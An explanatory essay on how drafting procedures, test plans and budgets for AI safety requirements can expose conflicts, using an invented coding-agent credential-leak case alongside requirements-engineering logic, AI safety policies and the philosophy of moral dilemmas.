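# Operationalising a Safety Requirement as a Way to Find Contradictions in It

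## What it means to operationalise a safety requirement

A safety requirement states what a system, or the organisation that runs it, must achieve or avoid, but leaves open how. Operationalising the requirement means turning it into steps, tests, triggers or amounts that named people could carry out and check. Requirements engineers have studied this work for decades, using mine pumps and flight controls as examples. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, often starting from much vaguer sentences. The work may have a use beyond compliance, because someone who tries to write a plan that satisfies a seemingly coherent set of requirements may find that no plan can.

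### A leaked key

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision. The company's safety policy contains these two rules:

- R1: The agent must take no irreversible action without a human's approval.
- R2: The agent must stop any leak of credentials within 10 seconds.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that programs use to get into databases and cloud accounts. Both rules are sensible, and a board could adopt them in one meeting without objection. R1 keeps the agent from wiping a customer database on a bad guess, and R2 is needed because anyone who copies a key can use it immediately.

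An engineer then gets the job of writing the procedure. She starts with the most ordinary case, in which the agent uploads a file to a public code repository and the file contains a live database key. Her first draft has four steps:

1. The agent detects the key in the public file.
2. The agent asks the reviewer on duty for approval to revoke the key.
3. The reviewer checks which services depend on the key, and answers.
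4. The agent revokes the key.

To write step 2, which R1 requires, she has to find out whether revoking a key is reversible. She learns that the database provider cannot restore a revoked key, and that every program using the key stops working until someone issues a new one. For step 3 she asks the reviewers how long they take, and they say about four minutes. She cannot finish the draft, because at the tenth second the agent has either revoked the key without approval, which breaks R1, or is still waiting, which breaks R2.

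She looks for a way to satisfy both rules. Taking the file down is quick and reversible, but anyone who copied the key still has it. Suspending the key at once and leaving its revocation to the reviewer would satisfy both rules, but this provider doesn't let customers suspend a key and switch it back on later. She could also ask the head of security to give one advance approval for revoking every key that turns up in public. The drafters of R1 never settled whether that counts as "a human's approval", and some of them wanted a person to look at each case.

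The agent can obey both R1 and R2 on any day without a leak, so this is a conflict, which arises in a particular situation. It would be a contradiction if no behaviour could ever satisfy both rules. Finding the conflict also required two facts that neither rule states, that revocation is permanent and that review takes four minutes.

### Procedure, test plan and budget

The engineer's list of steps is a compliance procedure, which specifies who does what and when. The same two rules would look rather different as a test plan, which specifies what result counts as a pass, or as a budget, which specifies how much risk, time, money or computing power the company will allow.

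For a test plan, she would plant a dummy key in a public file. First she has to decide whether the 10 seconds start when the key becomes public or when the agent detects it, and what counts as proof of approval. Suppose she decides that a run passes if the key is revoked within 10 seconds of publication and the log shows an approval before the revocation. Since reviewers take four minutes, no run will pass. But she could just as easily write a separate test for each rule. The test for R2 might use a script that approves every request instantly to save the reviewers time, and the test for R1 might not measure time. Both tests would pass, and the system would go into service with the conflict undetected.

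A time budget starts from the 10 seconds allowed. If detection takes one second and revocation another, eight remain for the human, who needs 240. The company could hire enough staff to keep someone always on duty. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes more than four full-time staff, and even then it is doubtful that anyone can judge a revocation in eight seconds. Or the company could accept more risk, in the form of a certain number of wrongly revoked keys each year or a certain number of leaks that run for four minutes. Quantifying these options helps whoever must decide, but it can also make a conflict between two rules look like a staff shortage.

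Operationalising a safety requirement raises familiar questions. Clemson University's *Checklist* of the qualities of good requirements includes whether a requirement conflicts with others, whether one can define a clear pass or fail criterion for it, and whether a team can satisfy it within budget and on schedule. People have to answer roughly the same questions when they write a procedure, a test plan and a budget.

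### Where AI safety requirements appear

R1 and R2 are invented, but published documents contain milder versions of them. A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, sets out how a developer's AI models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's own specification, the Model Spec, as "an interface, not an implementation". The Model Spec's guidance on side effects tells models to minimise irreversible actions, and to balance this against completing the task quickly and effectively. Because the two aims only have to be balanced, they never clash outright, but whoever writes the procedure must work out how many seconds of delay avoiding an irreversible action is worth. OpenAI has already done part of this operational work. Alongside the article it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many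 of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples.

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. In the version METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Somebody has to decide how much help is significant, and the *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineering, lists "significant" among the vague words that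 engineers should avoid. Companies revise these policies often, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists a later version of Anthropic's. Governments have begun to build on the policies. As METR notes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers.

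A technical standard records the terms, methods or minimum practice that a committee of experts has agreed on, so that companies can adopt it and auditors can check against it. That agreement is the main safeguard of the standard's quality. IEEE, the engineering association that co-publishes the requirements standard discussed below, states in the standard's foreword that it does not independently test or verify the information in its standards.

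A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a safety case, which covers one system, with a safety framework, which is a policy for a whole company. The paper's illustrative sketch turns the requirement "no unacceptable risk" into a numerical budget by counting risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

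### Where the idea comes from

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask how he could know what pressure he had reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the doctrine of that name to his book *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His best example was simultaneity. Physicists knew how to judge whether two events in the same place were simultaneous, and they assumed that the word also applied to events far apart. Einstein saw that distant events need a different operation, and he proposed sending a light beam from each event to the midpoint between them and checking whether the beams arrive together. Bridgman thought that anyone who had asked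 for the operation would have noticed from the start that one was missing for distant events. He also pointed out that someone who wants to measure a moving street car with a metre stick must first decide how to get aboard with it, and that this choice might affect the result.

Most of Bridgman's examples are gaps, though. "Simultaneous" had no settled meaning for distant events, which is a different fault from having two incompatible meanings. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard his doctrine as extreme and outmoded, and Einstein replied to him that a physical theory need not have an operational test for every assertion. But the story of the leaked key does not depend on the doctrine, since one can hold that "irreversible" means something before anyone writes a procedure and still learn a good deal from writing one.

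In software, "operationalisation" became a technical term in the 1990s, within a school called goal-oriented requirements engineering. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) surveys the school's methods. Engineers begin with a goal, such as safe train travel, that may need the cooperation of many people, devices and programs. They ask how to achieve it and split it into smaller goals until each is the responsibility of a single agent. A goal assigned to the new software becomes a requirement, while one assigned to anything else becomes an assumption, which the software cannot enforce. "The reviewer answers within eight seconds" is an assumption, and in the leaked-key case it is false. Many of the requirements in AI policy would count as goals in this vocabulary, because nobody has yet divided up the responsibility for them.

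The last step down, from a small goal to particular operations, is the one that Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, defined in 2002. They attach conditions to each operation the software can perform. A required precondition is a permission: the software may perform the operation only when the condition is true. A trigger condition is an obligation: the software must perform the operation when the condition is true, provided that the operation is possible at all. (They call this last proviso the domain precondition.) A specification is consistent only if every obligation comes with permission:

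ReqTrig ∧ DomPre ⇒ ReqPre

In words, whenever the trigger is true and the operation is possible, the required precondition must be true as well.

R1 gives the operation "revoke the key" a required precondition, that a human has approved, and R2 gives it a trigger. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's pattern for goals with a deadline, the obligation falls due one time unit before the deadline because the operation takes one unit. If time is counted in seconds, the agent must act at second nine if the key is still live. At second nine, the key is live and nobody has approved, so the agent is both required to revoke the key and forbidden from doing so, and the formula fails.

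Letier and van Lamsweerde write that such failures can be traced back to conflicts between the goals, and that engineers do better to resolve them there than among the operations. This supports the view that the conflict existed before the drafting. But their definition of a correct operationalisation also requires minimality, which means that the conditions on operations must be no stronger than the goal needs. R2 requires the agent to stop the leak but does not mention revocation. If the provider could suspend keys, "must revoke" would be stronger than R2, and the engineer would have introduced the conflict by writing it.

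Engineering standards treat this as quality control. *ImReq* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking requirements, summarises the criteria in the international standard on requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (*Systems and software engineering*, 2018). Each requirement should be verifiable, meaning that someone can confirm it by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test, and feasible within technical, cost and schedule limits. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) points out that 29148 applies consistency to a set of requirements, not to any single one. In INCOSE's wording, the members of a consistent set do not conflict or overlap.

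R1 and R2 would each do fairly well on a sheet that scores requirements one at a time. But even a single requirement can't be fully assessed from its wording alone. *ImReq* counts six of the standard's nine characteristics of an individual requirement as ones a reader can assess from the statement itself, and three, including feasibility, as ones that require information about the project, such as the four minutes. Yet ISO/IEC/IEEE defines requirements verification as "confirmation by examination" that the requirements are well-formed, which a note to the definition explains as a review.

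### The question

When people draft the procedure, test plan or budget for a safety requirement, do they find incoherence that was already there and that they would have missed by only reading the abstract text?

A clash was "already there" if it follows from the requirements together with facts that held before anyone started drafting. In the leaked-key case, those facts included the permanence of revocation and the speed of the reviewers. A decision to use revocation where suspension would have been enough does not count as such a fact. Disagreement between colleagues is also different from incompatibility between rules, since two people can disagree bitterly about a rule that is consistent. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus on the Model Spec, especially when they write the tradeoffs down precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. This supports precise drafting,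 though it is only one company's impression of its own process.

Whether a reader would have missed the contradiction depends on who the reader is. A board member would probably accept R1 and R2 without comment. An engineer who had once revoked a production key and spent the night repairing the damage might object as soon as she heard them, without seeing a procedure. If so, she noticed the problem because of her experience, or the habit of thinking about particular cases, and a company could have had the same benefit by inviting her to the meeting.

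## Contradictions and the defects mistaken for them

An engineer who cannot finish the leaked-key procedure will probably report that the policy contradicts itself. People say this about almost anything that blocks a plan, including a rule that costs too much and a word that two departments read differently. The distinction matters because the company has to rewrite two rules that nobody could ever obey together, but it can fix a shortage of reviewers without changing the rules.

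People use the word "contradiction" for at least seven defects: contradiction proper, conflict, unrealisability, infeasibility, unverifiability, ambiguity and gap. The first three have exact logical tests, but the tests for the other four are rougher because they depend on budgets, evidence and wording.

### Contradiction

In *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, the philosopher C. L. Hamblin treats a set of rules as dividing the possible sequences of events into legal and illegal ones. A set of requirements is satisfiable if at least one sequence is legal, and contradictory if none is.

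To test this by machine, engineers write the requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next step", to the usual "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of events, which runs on forever. Suppose the leaked-key company also adopted these two rules:

- The agent must hold a valid database key at all times.
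- The agent must hold no valid database key between midnight and 6 a.m.

*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) describes the tableau method, a well-known procedure for checking such a pair. A program splits each requirement into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on. Where a requirement leaves a choice, the program follows each option as a separate branch. It deletes any branch that needs something to be true and false at once, and any branch on which an event that must eventually happen never does. If no branch survives, the requirements are unsatisfiable. Here the program deletes every branch, because each one reaches midnight, when the agent must both have a key and not have one. Anyone reading the two requirements side by side would also notice this contradiction.

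The original rules also pass this test. R1 forbids irreversible actions without a human's approval, and R2 gives the agent 10 seconds to stop a leak, so any sequence with no leaks and no irreversible actions satisfies both. But passing shows little, because a rule of the form "if X happens, do Y" holds automatically wherever X never happens. Even "revoke every leaked key" and "never revoke a leaked key" are jointly satisfiable, since an agent obeys both if no key ever leaks. Many safety requirements have this conditional form, and a satisfiability test will pass most of them even if they cause problems later.

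### Conflict

Requirements engineers often illustrate the problem with a pump in a mine. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. Degiovanni and colleagues point out that both goals can be satisfied in a mine where the water never rises or methane never appears. The goals conflict only when the water is high and methane is present at the same time.

The usual definition for such cases comes from van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*. The circumstance that causes the trouble is a boundary condition. Let Dom stand for the relevant facts about the world, and let G1 to Gn be the goals. A circumstance B is a boundary condition if it passes three tests:

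1. Inconsistency: {Dom, B, G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn} ⊨ false. Given the facts and B, the goals cannot all hold.
2. Minimality: {Dom, B, all the goals except Gi} ⊭ false, for every i. Leaving out any one goal makes the rest possible again.
3. Non-triviality: B ≠ ¬(G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn). B is not just the statement that somebody has failed to meet the goals.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so "⊨ false" means that a combination is impossible. The non-triviality condition rules out "the agent breaks R1 or R2", which would otherwise count as a boundary condition for any two rules that are separately possible.

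In the leaked-key example, B is "a key leaks and no reviewer answers within 10 seconds". Dom contains three facts. Revoking the key takes about a second and is the only way to stop a leak. Nobody can undo a revocation. There is no approval until a reviewer has looked at the case and answered.

1. Suppose that B is true and the agent obeys both rules. By R2, the leak ends within 10 seconds, so the agent has revoked the key. Revocation is irreversible, so by R1 the agent had approval first. Then a reviewer answered within the 10 seconds, and B is false after all. The combination is impossible.
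2. Without R1, the agent revokes the key at once. Without R2, it waits four minutes for the reviewer. Either course is possible while B is true.
3. B is about a leak and a reviewer, and it differs from "the agent breaks R1 or R2". An agent that wipes a customer database unasked on a quiet afternoon breaks R1 while B is false.

So B is a boundary condition, and R1 and R2 are in conflict. The result depends on Dom. If the provider starts letting customers suspend keys, the inconsistency condition fails, because the agent can stop the leak reversibly and wait. If the engineer instead adds to Dom that reviewers always need four minutes, "a key leaks" is a boundary condition by itself.

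Degiovanni and colleagues call one boundary condition more general than another if the other implies it, and "a key leaks" is more general in this sense. General conditions are useful because they catch more cases, but padding a condition with unrelated cases also makes it more general. "A key leaks and no reviewer answers within 10 seconds, or the agent wipes a database unasked" passes all three tests and is more general than B, although the added half is plain disobedience. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) mentions generality as a proposed measure for weeding out redundant boundary conditions. The padded version would rank above B by that measure. The number of boundary conditions a tool reports is therefore a poor guide to how many conflicts a policy has.

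Minimality helps distinguish a conflict from an obstacle, van Lamsweerde's word for a circumstance that defeats a single goal. Suppose a key leaks while the provider's revocation service is down. R2 is then impossible with or without R1, so this is not a boundary condition for the pair. A team that mistook it for a conflict might weaken the approval rule and still be unable to stop the leak. The team needs a second way to revoke keys.

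A witness situation is one concrete case from the class that a boundary condition describes, such as a key that appears in a public file at 3:14 a.m. while the only reviewer is asleep. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) look for "inconsistencies" in an AI model specification. These are conflicts in this sense, each with its witness situation.

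Finding a conflict does not oblige anyone to remove it. *ACoRe* (2023), a paper on automated repair, puts an assessment stage between identification and resolution, in which engineers rank conflicts by likelihood and severity before they change the specification. A company that has never leaked a key might reasonably leave R1 and R2 alone for a while, provided the agent has instructions about which rule to break.

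### Unrealisability

An agent may also be unable to meet a requirement that conflicts with nothing, because it lacks the necessary information or control. Formally, a requirement is realisable if some strategy meets it whatever the environment does, where a strategy picks each action using only the inputs so far.

Computer scientists came to this notion when they tried to derive programs automatically from specifications. As Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recounts, researchers concluded around 1981 that a specification is realisable exactly if it is satisfiable. That is acceptable only when the environment cooperates fully. Pnueli's counterexample concerns a program that receives requests and issues grants:

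always (grant now ⇔ request in the next step)

In words, the rule is to grant at a step exactly when a request comes at the next step. The rule is satisfiable, because anyone with a list of all future requests could fill in the right grants. For example, if requests arrive at steps 2, 3 and 5, grants at steps 1, 2 and 4 meet it. But the program has no such list, so the rule, in Pnueli's phrase, "requires clairvoyance". Every strategy can be defeated, because the environment can withhold the request at step 2 if the program grants at step 1, and send one if it doesn't.

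Reversing the order of the request and the grant makes the rule easy to satisfy. *SemML* (2025) uses the requirement that the system grant in the next step if and only if a request arrives now. A program can meet this by storing whether a request arrived in the previous step.

Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia, in *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*, add a condition between satisfiability and realisability. A specification is universally satisfiable if every sequence of inputs has some sequence of outputs that meets it, even if choosing those outputs requires knowing future inputs. Realisability implies universal satisfiability, which implies satisfiability, but neither converse holds. They also consider systems with look-ahead, which see some number of future inputs before choosing each output. One step of look-ahead would make Pnueli's rule realisable, and some real systems have look-ahead because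 the environment buffers its actions.

Knowing the future would not resolve the conflict between R1 and R2. An agent that knew all of next year's leaks and every reviewer's answers would still have no permitted action at 3:14 a.m. when a key is public and the reviewer is asleep. The pair is satisfiable but not universally satisfiable, so it is not realisable either. Pnueli's rule, by contrast, is universally satisfiable but not realisable.

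Conflict and unrealisability overlap, but they are separate defects. Pnueli's rule is unrealisable although no circumstance makes it impossible to meet. An agent can also sometimes meet conflicting requirements by avoiding the boundary condition. In the engineer's first case, the agent had uploaded the file itself. If nobody else could publish a key, an agent that searched every file before uploading would never reach the boundary condition, and R1 and R2 would be realisable together. They are not realisable together at this company, because employees also paste keys into public places. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) calls a specification unrealisable either because it is unsatisfiable or because no implementation behaves correctly on every input. Here "unrealisable" covers only specifications that some course of events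 would satisfy.

Attempts to repair a conflict can produce an unrealisable rule. Suppose the head of security sets aside the 10-second limit and proposes an exception under which the agent must revoke without approval if and only if the reviewer will never answer. The right action would be clear in hindsight, but the agent cannot know it at the time. If it revokes after an hour of silence, the reviewer may answer a minute later, and the agent will have acted too soon. If it keeps waiting, the reviewer may never answer, and the agent will have failed to revoke when it should have. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) describes the same problem in a program that shares a resource between two clients. The program may take the resource back from a client only if the client has released it or never will, but it cannot tell which clients have stopped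 responding for good.

The obvious repair is a timeout, such as eight seconds of silence. A timeout is realisable because it refers only to the past. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the requirement is about, so some reviewers who would have refused at the ninth second will find the key already gone.

In another paper of 2002, Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, ask whether one particular agent can realise a goal, given the variables it can monitor and those it can control. They prove that it cannot if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. Each has a version for the leaked key:

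- The agent cannot monitor something the goal depends on. "Revoke any key that an outsider has copied" fails because the agent does not see who copies a public file.
- The agent cannot control what the goal constrains. "A reviewer must answer within eight seconds" is not a duty one can give to the agent.
- The goal depends on the future, as the head of security's exception does.
- An outside circumstance can make the goal impossible. This is the case of the revocation service that is down.
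- The goal has no deadline. An agent that must "eventually" revoke every leaked key can put it off forever, and there is no moment at which anyone can say that it has broken the rule.

Letier and van Lamsweerde's definition is stricter than the one based on strategies. A pump controller that cannot detect the water level can still ensure that the pump is on whenever the water is high by never switching it off. Their definition excludes this strategy because the controller restricts itself more than the goal requires. An agent that revoked every key in the company every nine seconds would similarly meet R2, but no program could keep a working key. R2 is realisable by that agent under the looser definition. Anyone who reports that a safety requirement is or is not realisable needs to state whether a useless strategy counts.

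Engineers often repair an unrealisable specification by assuming something about the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example that its authors simplified from their own hardware specifications. The system must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant in the step after a cancel signal. It cannot meet both requirements if the environment sends a request and cancels in that step and every later one. The paper's repair is to assume that the environment will at some point stop cancelling while a request is waiting. Assuming that "the reviewer answers within eight seconds" would likewise make R1 and R2 realisable together, but the key would still stay public on a night when the reviewer did not answer in time.

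Realisability can also depend on details that a drafter would probably not think to state. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)* (2023) gives an example in which an input of 0 requires the next output to be greater than 1, and an input of 2 requires the current output to be less than 2. If the environment plays 0 and then 2, the system needs a number strictly between 1 and 2. No integer satisfies this, so the specification is unrealisable over the integers. Over the real numbers, the system can output 1.5 every time. Similarly, if a safety policy does not say whether the clock counts whole seconds or fractions, it may be unclear whether the policy is realisable.

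### Cost and evidence

An infeasible requirement can be met in principle, but not with the time, money or techniques available. Suppose R2 allowed five minutes instead of 10 seconds. Reviewers need four minutes, so the agent can obey both rules as long as a reviewer is always on duty. A start-up with three engineers cannot staff reviews around the clock, so its agent cannot always obey both rules, even though the rules do not conflict.

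The 10-second version is harder to classify. The clash depends on slow reviewers and on a provider that cannot suspend keys, and the company could in principle change both, for example by paying to move its databases to another provider. The engineer has found a conflict if she treats the provider as fixed, but only an expensive requirement if she treats it as replaceable. Logic alone does not determine which facts belong in Dom, so a report of a conflict is incomplete without a list of the facts its writer held fixed. The classification also affects what the board does next, since it will start editing the rules if told there is a conflict but ask for a price quote if told the requirement is infeasible.

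An unverifiable requirement may be met, but nobody can show that it is without an impractical amount of work. An example is the rule "reviewers must wrongly approve fewer than one revocation in a million". To be 95% confident of this by testing alone, the company would need about three million test cases without a mistake. At four minutes each, that comes to 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of one person's full-time work. The reviewers might be that accurate. Lowering their workload or replacing them would not help, because the problem is showing their accuracy. The company can instead make a weaker claim or rely on evidence other than trials.

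Other requirements are unverifiable because they have no clear-cut point of success. Van Lamsweerde calls these "soft goals", such as minimising cost, and distinguishes them from goals that can be verified. "Disrupt customers as little as possible" is a soft goal. It can help the engineer choose between two procedures, but no test can show that a procedure fails to meet it.

### Wording

An ambiguous requirement has more than one reasonable reading, and the readings disagree about some case. The leaked-key rules contain at least three ambiguities. While drafting, the engineer found that it was unclear whether advance approval counts and when the 10 seconds start. The third ambiguity is the word "irreversible", which may mean that nobody can restore the old key or that nobody can restore the service. These readings disagree because a new key would restore the service without restoring the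 old key.

The policy has three ambiguities with two readings each, which gives eight versions. R1 and R2 conflict in only two of them, where approval must be case by case and revocation counts as irreversible. Those two versions differ only in when the clock starts, and the reviewer is minutes too late either way. A colleague who denies that R1 and R2 conflict may therefore be reasoning correctly from a different reading. Choosing a reading can also remove the conflict without changing the wording of the rules. Whether that repairs the policy or evades the problem depends on what the drafters wanted the approval rule to protect.

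A gap is a relevant situation in which the requirements do not determine what to do. Suppose a reviewer approves in time and the agent revokes the key. Every program that used the key stops working, and neither rule makes anyone responsible for issuing a new one. The agent complies whether it issues a new key or does nothing, whereas in a conflict no available action would comply.

Van Lamsweerde gives a test for gaps. Let R be the requirements, As the assumptions about people and devices outside the software, D the facts about the domain, and g a goal:

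R, As, D ⊨ g, with R, As, D ⊭ false

The requirements are complete for the goal if one can prove the goal from them, together with the assumptions and the facts. "Services recover within an hour of a revocation" does not follow from R1 and R2, so there is a gap relative to that goal. The second half of the formula is needed because anything follows from a contradiction, and a contradictory specification would otherwise count as complete for every goal.

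Missing requirements deserve at least as much attention as contradictory ones. *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, says they are among the major sources of software failure and often result from designing for an over-ideal system without anticipating what could go wrong. But calling a missing requirement a contradiction leads people to look for something to delete when they need to add something.

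### Dilemmas and consistency

On these definitions, real contradictions will be rare in safety policies. Philosophers have argued over whether this is the right way to use the word "contradiction". Some worried that a moral code must be inconsistent if it gives a person two obligations and the person can fulfil only one. According to McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, this worry was part of the reason Kant, Mill and Ross tried to show that their theories allow no genuine dilemmas.

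Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980), in *Moral dilemmas and consistency*, argued that dilemmas are real and that they do not make a code inconsistent. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if they could all be true together, and Marcus applied this idea to rules. A set of rules is consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable", whatever circumstances arise in that world. A promise to meet a student may clash with the duty to help the victim of an accident, but the rules behind them are still consistent, because there could be a world in which no such accident ever prevents someone from keeping a promise.

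R1 and R2 pass Marcus's test because people could obey both in a world without leaks, in one where providers can suspend keys, or in one where reviewers answer in five seconds. Marcus's test keeps the rules fixed and lets the facts vary, whereas the boundary-condition test also keeps the facts in Dom fixed. So a philosopher who calls the policy consistent and an engineer who says that it breaks down at 3:14 a.m. can both be right, because they are applying different tests.

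Using "contradiction" in Marcus's sense makes a claim of contradiction easy to check. Whoever makes the claim has to show that no possible world satisfies all the requirements, and a single world that does is enough to refute it. A witness situation proves only a conflict. But her definition excludes some pairs that most people would call contradictory on sight. "Revoke every leaked key" and "never revoke a leaked key" are consistent under it, since a world without leaks satisfies both.

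McConnell accepts the definition but replies that it misses what people were worried about. An American defence attorney must keep a client's disclosures confidential but also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. An attorney can obey both duties in a world where clients do not lie under oath, but that is "no comfort" to one whose client has just done so. McConnell argues that the rules are not "uniquely action-guiding". Rules can fail in this way by recommending nothing (a gap) or by recommending incompatible actions (a conflict).

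One can press the reply further with two principles that McConnell discusses. One is that "ought" implies "can". The other is that someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both:

(OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B)

At 3:14 a.m., the agent ought to stop the leak within 10 seconds, and it ought to have approval before it revokes the key. By the second principle, it ought to do both. But it cannot do both, so by "ought implies can" it is not the case that it ought to do both. These two conclusions strictly contradict each other, so anyone who believes in real dilemmas has to give up one of the principles.

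However, the derivation needs the leak and the sleeping reviewer as premises. It shows that the two rules, the two principles and the facts of that night cannot all be true, which does not refute Marcus's claim about the rules alone. McConnell's point is about importance, and it seems right for safety requirements. A company adopts such rules for the world in which it will run the agent, so their consistency in some other world matters very little to it. A conflict can be as serious a defect as a contradiction, and more dangerous if nobody notices it until a key leaks.

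Demanding that a policy contain no conflicts at all would be the opposite mistake. McConnell sets out an argument that any moral theory rich enough to capture most of what people owe each other, in a world like ours, will produce conflicts. Very minimal theories can avoid them, such as his example of one that requires only silence and celibacy. An agent whose only duty is to do nothing irreversible will likewise never face the leaked-key conflict, but it will also leave the key where it is.

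McConnell mainly discusses conflicts in which two people can each do what they ought, but cannot both succeed. A review of one agent's rules would miss such a conflict. Antigone, for example, is obliged to bury her brother, and Creon is obliged to prevent it. Similarly, the coding agent might be required to revoke leaked keys while an on-call engineer is required to keep the payment service running. Each can obey on most nights, and each set of instructions looks fine by itself, but when the payment service's own key leaks, one of them has to fail. The principle about doing both does not directly apply here, because no single agent can choose the combined action, but the boundary-condition test does, because it covers the goals of the whole system together.

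### Telling them apart

The formal tests require a settled reading of every word, so it makes sense to look for ambiguity first. Anyone who then reports one of the other defects can state which reading and facts it depends on.

| Defect | Question that detects it | Could the abstract text alone reveal it? | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Would two careful readers disagree about whether some case complies? | Often | Choose a reading and write it down |
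| Gap | Is there a case that matters in which the requirements leave open what to do? | Only by comparison with a higher goal or a list of cases | Add a requirement |
| Contradiction | Is there no course of events at all in which every requirement holds? | Yes | Withdraw or rewrite a requirement |
| Conflict | Is there a possible circumstance that rules out meeting all the requirements, although dropping any one would help? | Sometimes, but many conflicts depend on facts about the domain | Rank the requirements, add an exception, or prevent the circumstance |
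| Unrealisability | Does compliance take information or control that the agent will not have? | Only if it is clear from the text what the agent can observe and control | Use an observable condition, give the agent more information or control, or assume something about the environment |
| Infeasibility | Would more money, more time or better techniques make compliance possible? | Rarely | Pay for it, relax the figure, or wait |
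| Unverifiability | If the requirement were met, could anyone afford to show it? | Sometimes, as with very small failure rates | Claim less, use other evidence, or measure a proxy |

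## Why drafting might expose a contradiction, and the objections

Most conflicts depend on facts about the domain that the wording leaves out, and someone who drafts a procedure has to look those facts up. The argument for drafting builds on this in five steps:

1. An abstract requirement leaves things open: which situations it covers, what threshold applies, who acts, on what information, by when and at whose cost.
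2. A usable procedure has to fix all of these.
3. For some sets of requirements, there is no acceptable way of fixing them all.
4. An honest attempt to draft a procedure for such a set will therefore fail at a point that the drafter can identify.
5. That failure shows a defect in the requirements.

The argument applies to conflicts as well as contradictions. Outright contradictions are rare in safety policies, so drafters should expect to find mostly conflicts.

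### What the wording leaves open

Even plain words leave details open. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use a person's height as their simplest example. Anyone who measures it has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Similarly, R1, the rule that the coding agent must take no irreversible action without a human's approval, doesn't specify who the human is or what that person must see before approving.

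Drafting a procedure is a waste of effort when the requirements leave nothing important open. Anyone can see, for example, that an agent cannot hold a valid database key at all times and also hold none at night. A harder case is a requirement that uses a word on which people hold rival views. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that it has several theoretical understandings, some of which conflict. An engineer can find out how long reviewers take by asking colleagues, but they can't settle what fairness is, so she takes a side if she has to fix its meaning.

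Another objection is that a procedure need not settle every case. The engineer might write that the agent revokes the key if it judges that waiting would do more harm, and many good procedures contain a line like that. But this only postpones the decision until 3:14 a.m., when the agent either revokes the key or doesn't. Postponing means nobody has to settle cases that never happen, but whoever decides in the moment has only a few seconds and may not have the authority. Test plans and budgets leave less room to postpone, because a tester needs a criterion for a pass and a budget line needs a figure.

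The claim that some sets of rules have no acceptable resolution depends heavily on what "acceptable" means. If any reading is allowed, a drafter can reconcile almost any two rules. For example, she could say that whoever installed the agent approved everything it would ever do. That reading is absurd because the approval rule exists so that a person can stop the agent before it does permanent damage. The purposes behind the rules therefore determine which resolutions are acceptable, and policies often omit them. Until the drafters of R1 decide whether a person must review each case, nobody can say whether advance approval is an acceptable resolution.

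### Silent resolution

The engineer in the leaked-key story stopped and reported that she couldn't finish. A colleague with a release due on Friday might instead add one line to a configuration file, marking all public-key revocations as approved in advance. The procedure runs and the tests pass, while the board still believes that a person looks at each irreversible action. No draft has failed, so nobody has a reason to reopen the policy. The most damaging objection to the argument is that drafting can hide a contradiction in this way, because a choice in a configuration file is harder to find than a clash between two sentences in a policy.

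It is hard to know how often drafters silently resolve a contradiction, since doing so successfully leaves no complaint behind. *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development* (Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo) describes a similar case at NASA, where analysts were translating fault-handling requirements for the International Space Station into a formal model. They found that the steps for diagnosing a fault would work only in a particular order, which the text did not give, so they assumed one and went on building the model. The translation did expose the gap, which counts in favour of drafting. But even these analysts, who were looking for errors, filled the gap themselves, and a programmer who isn't looking for errors has less reason to mention one.

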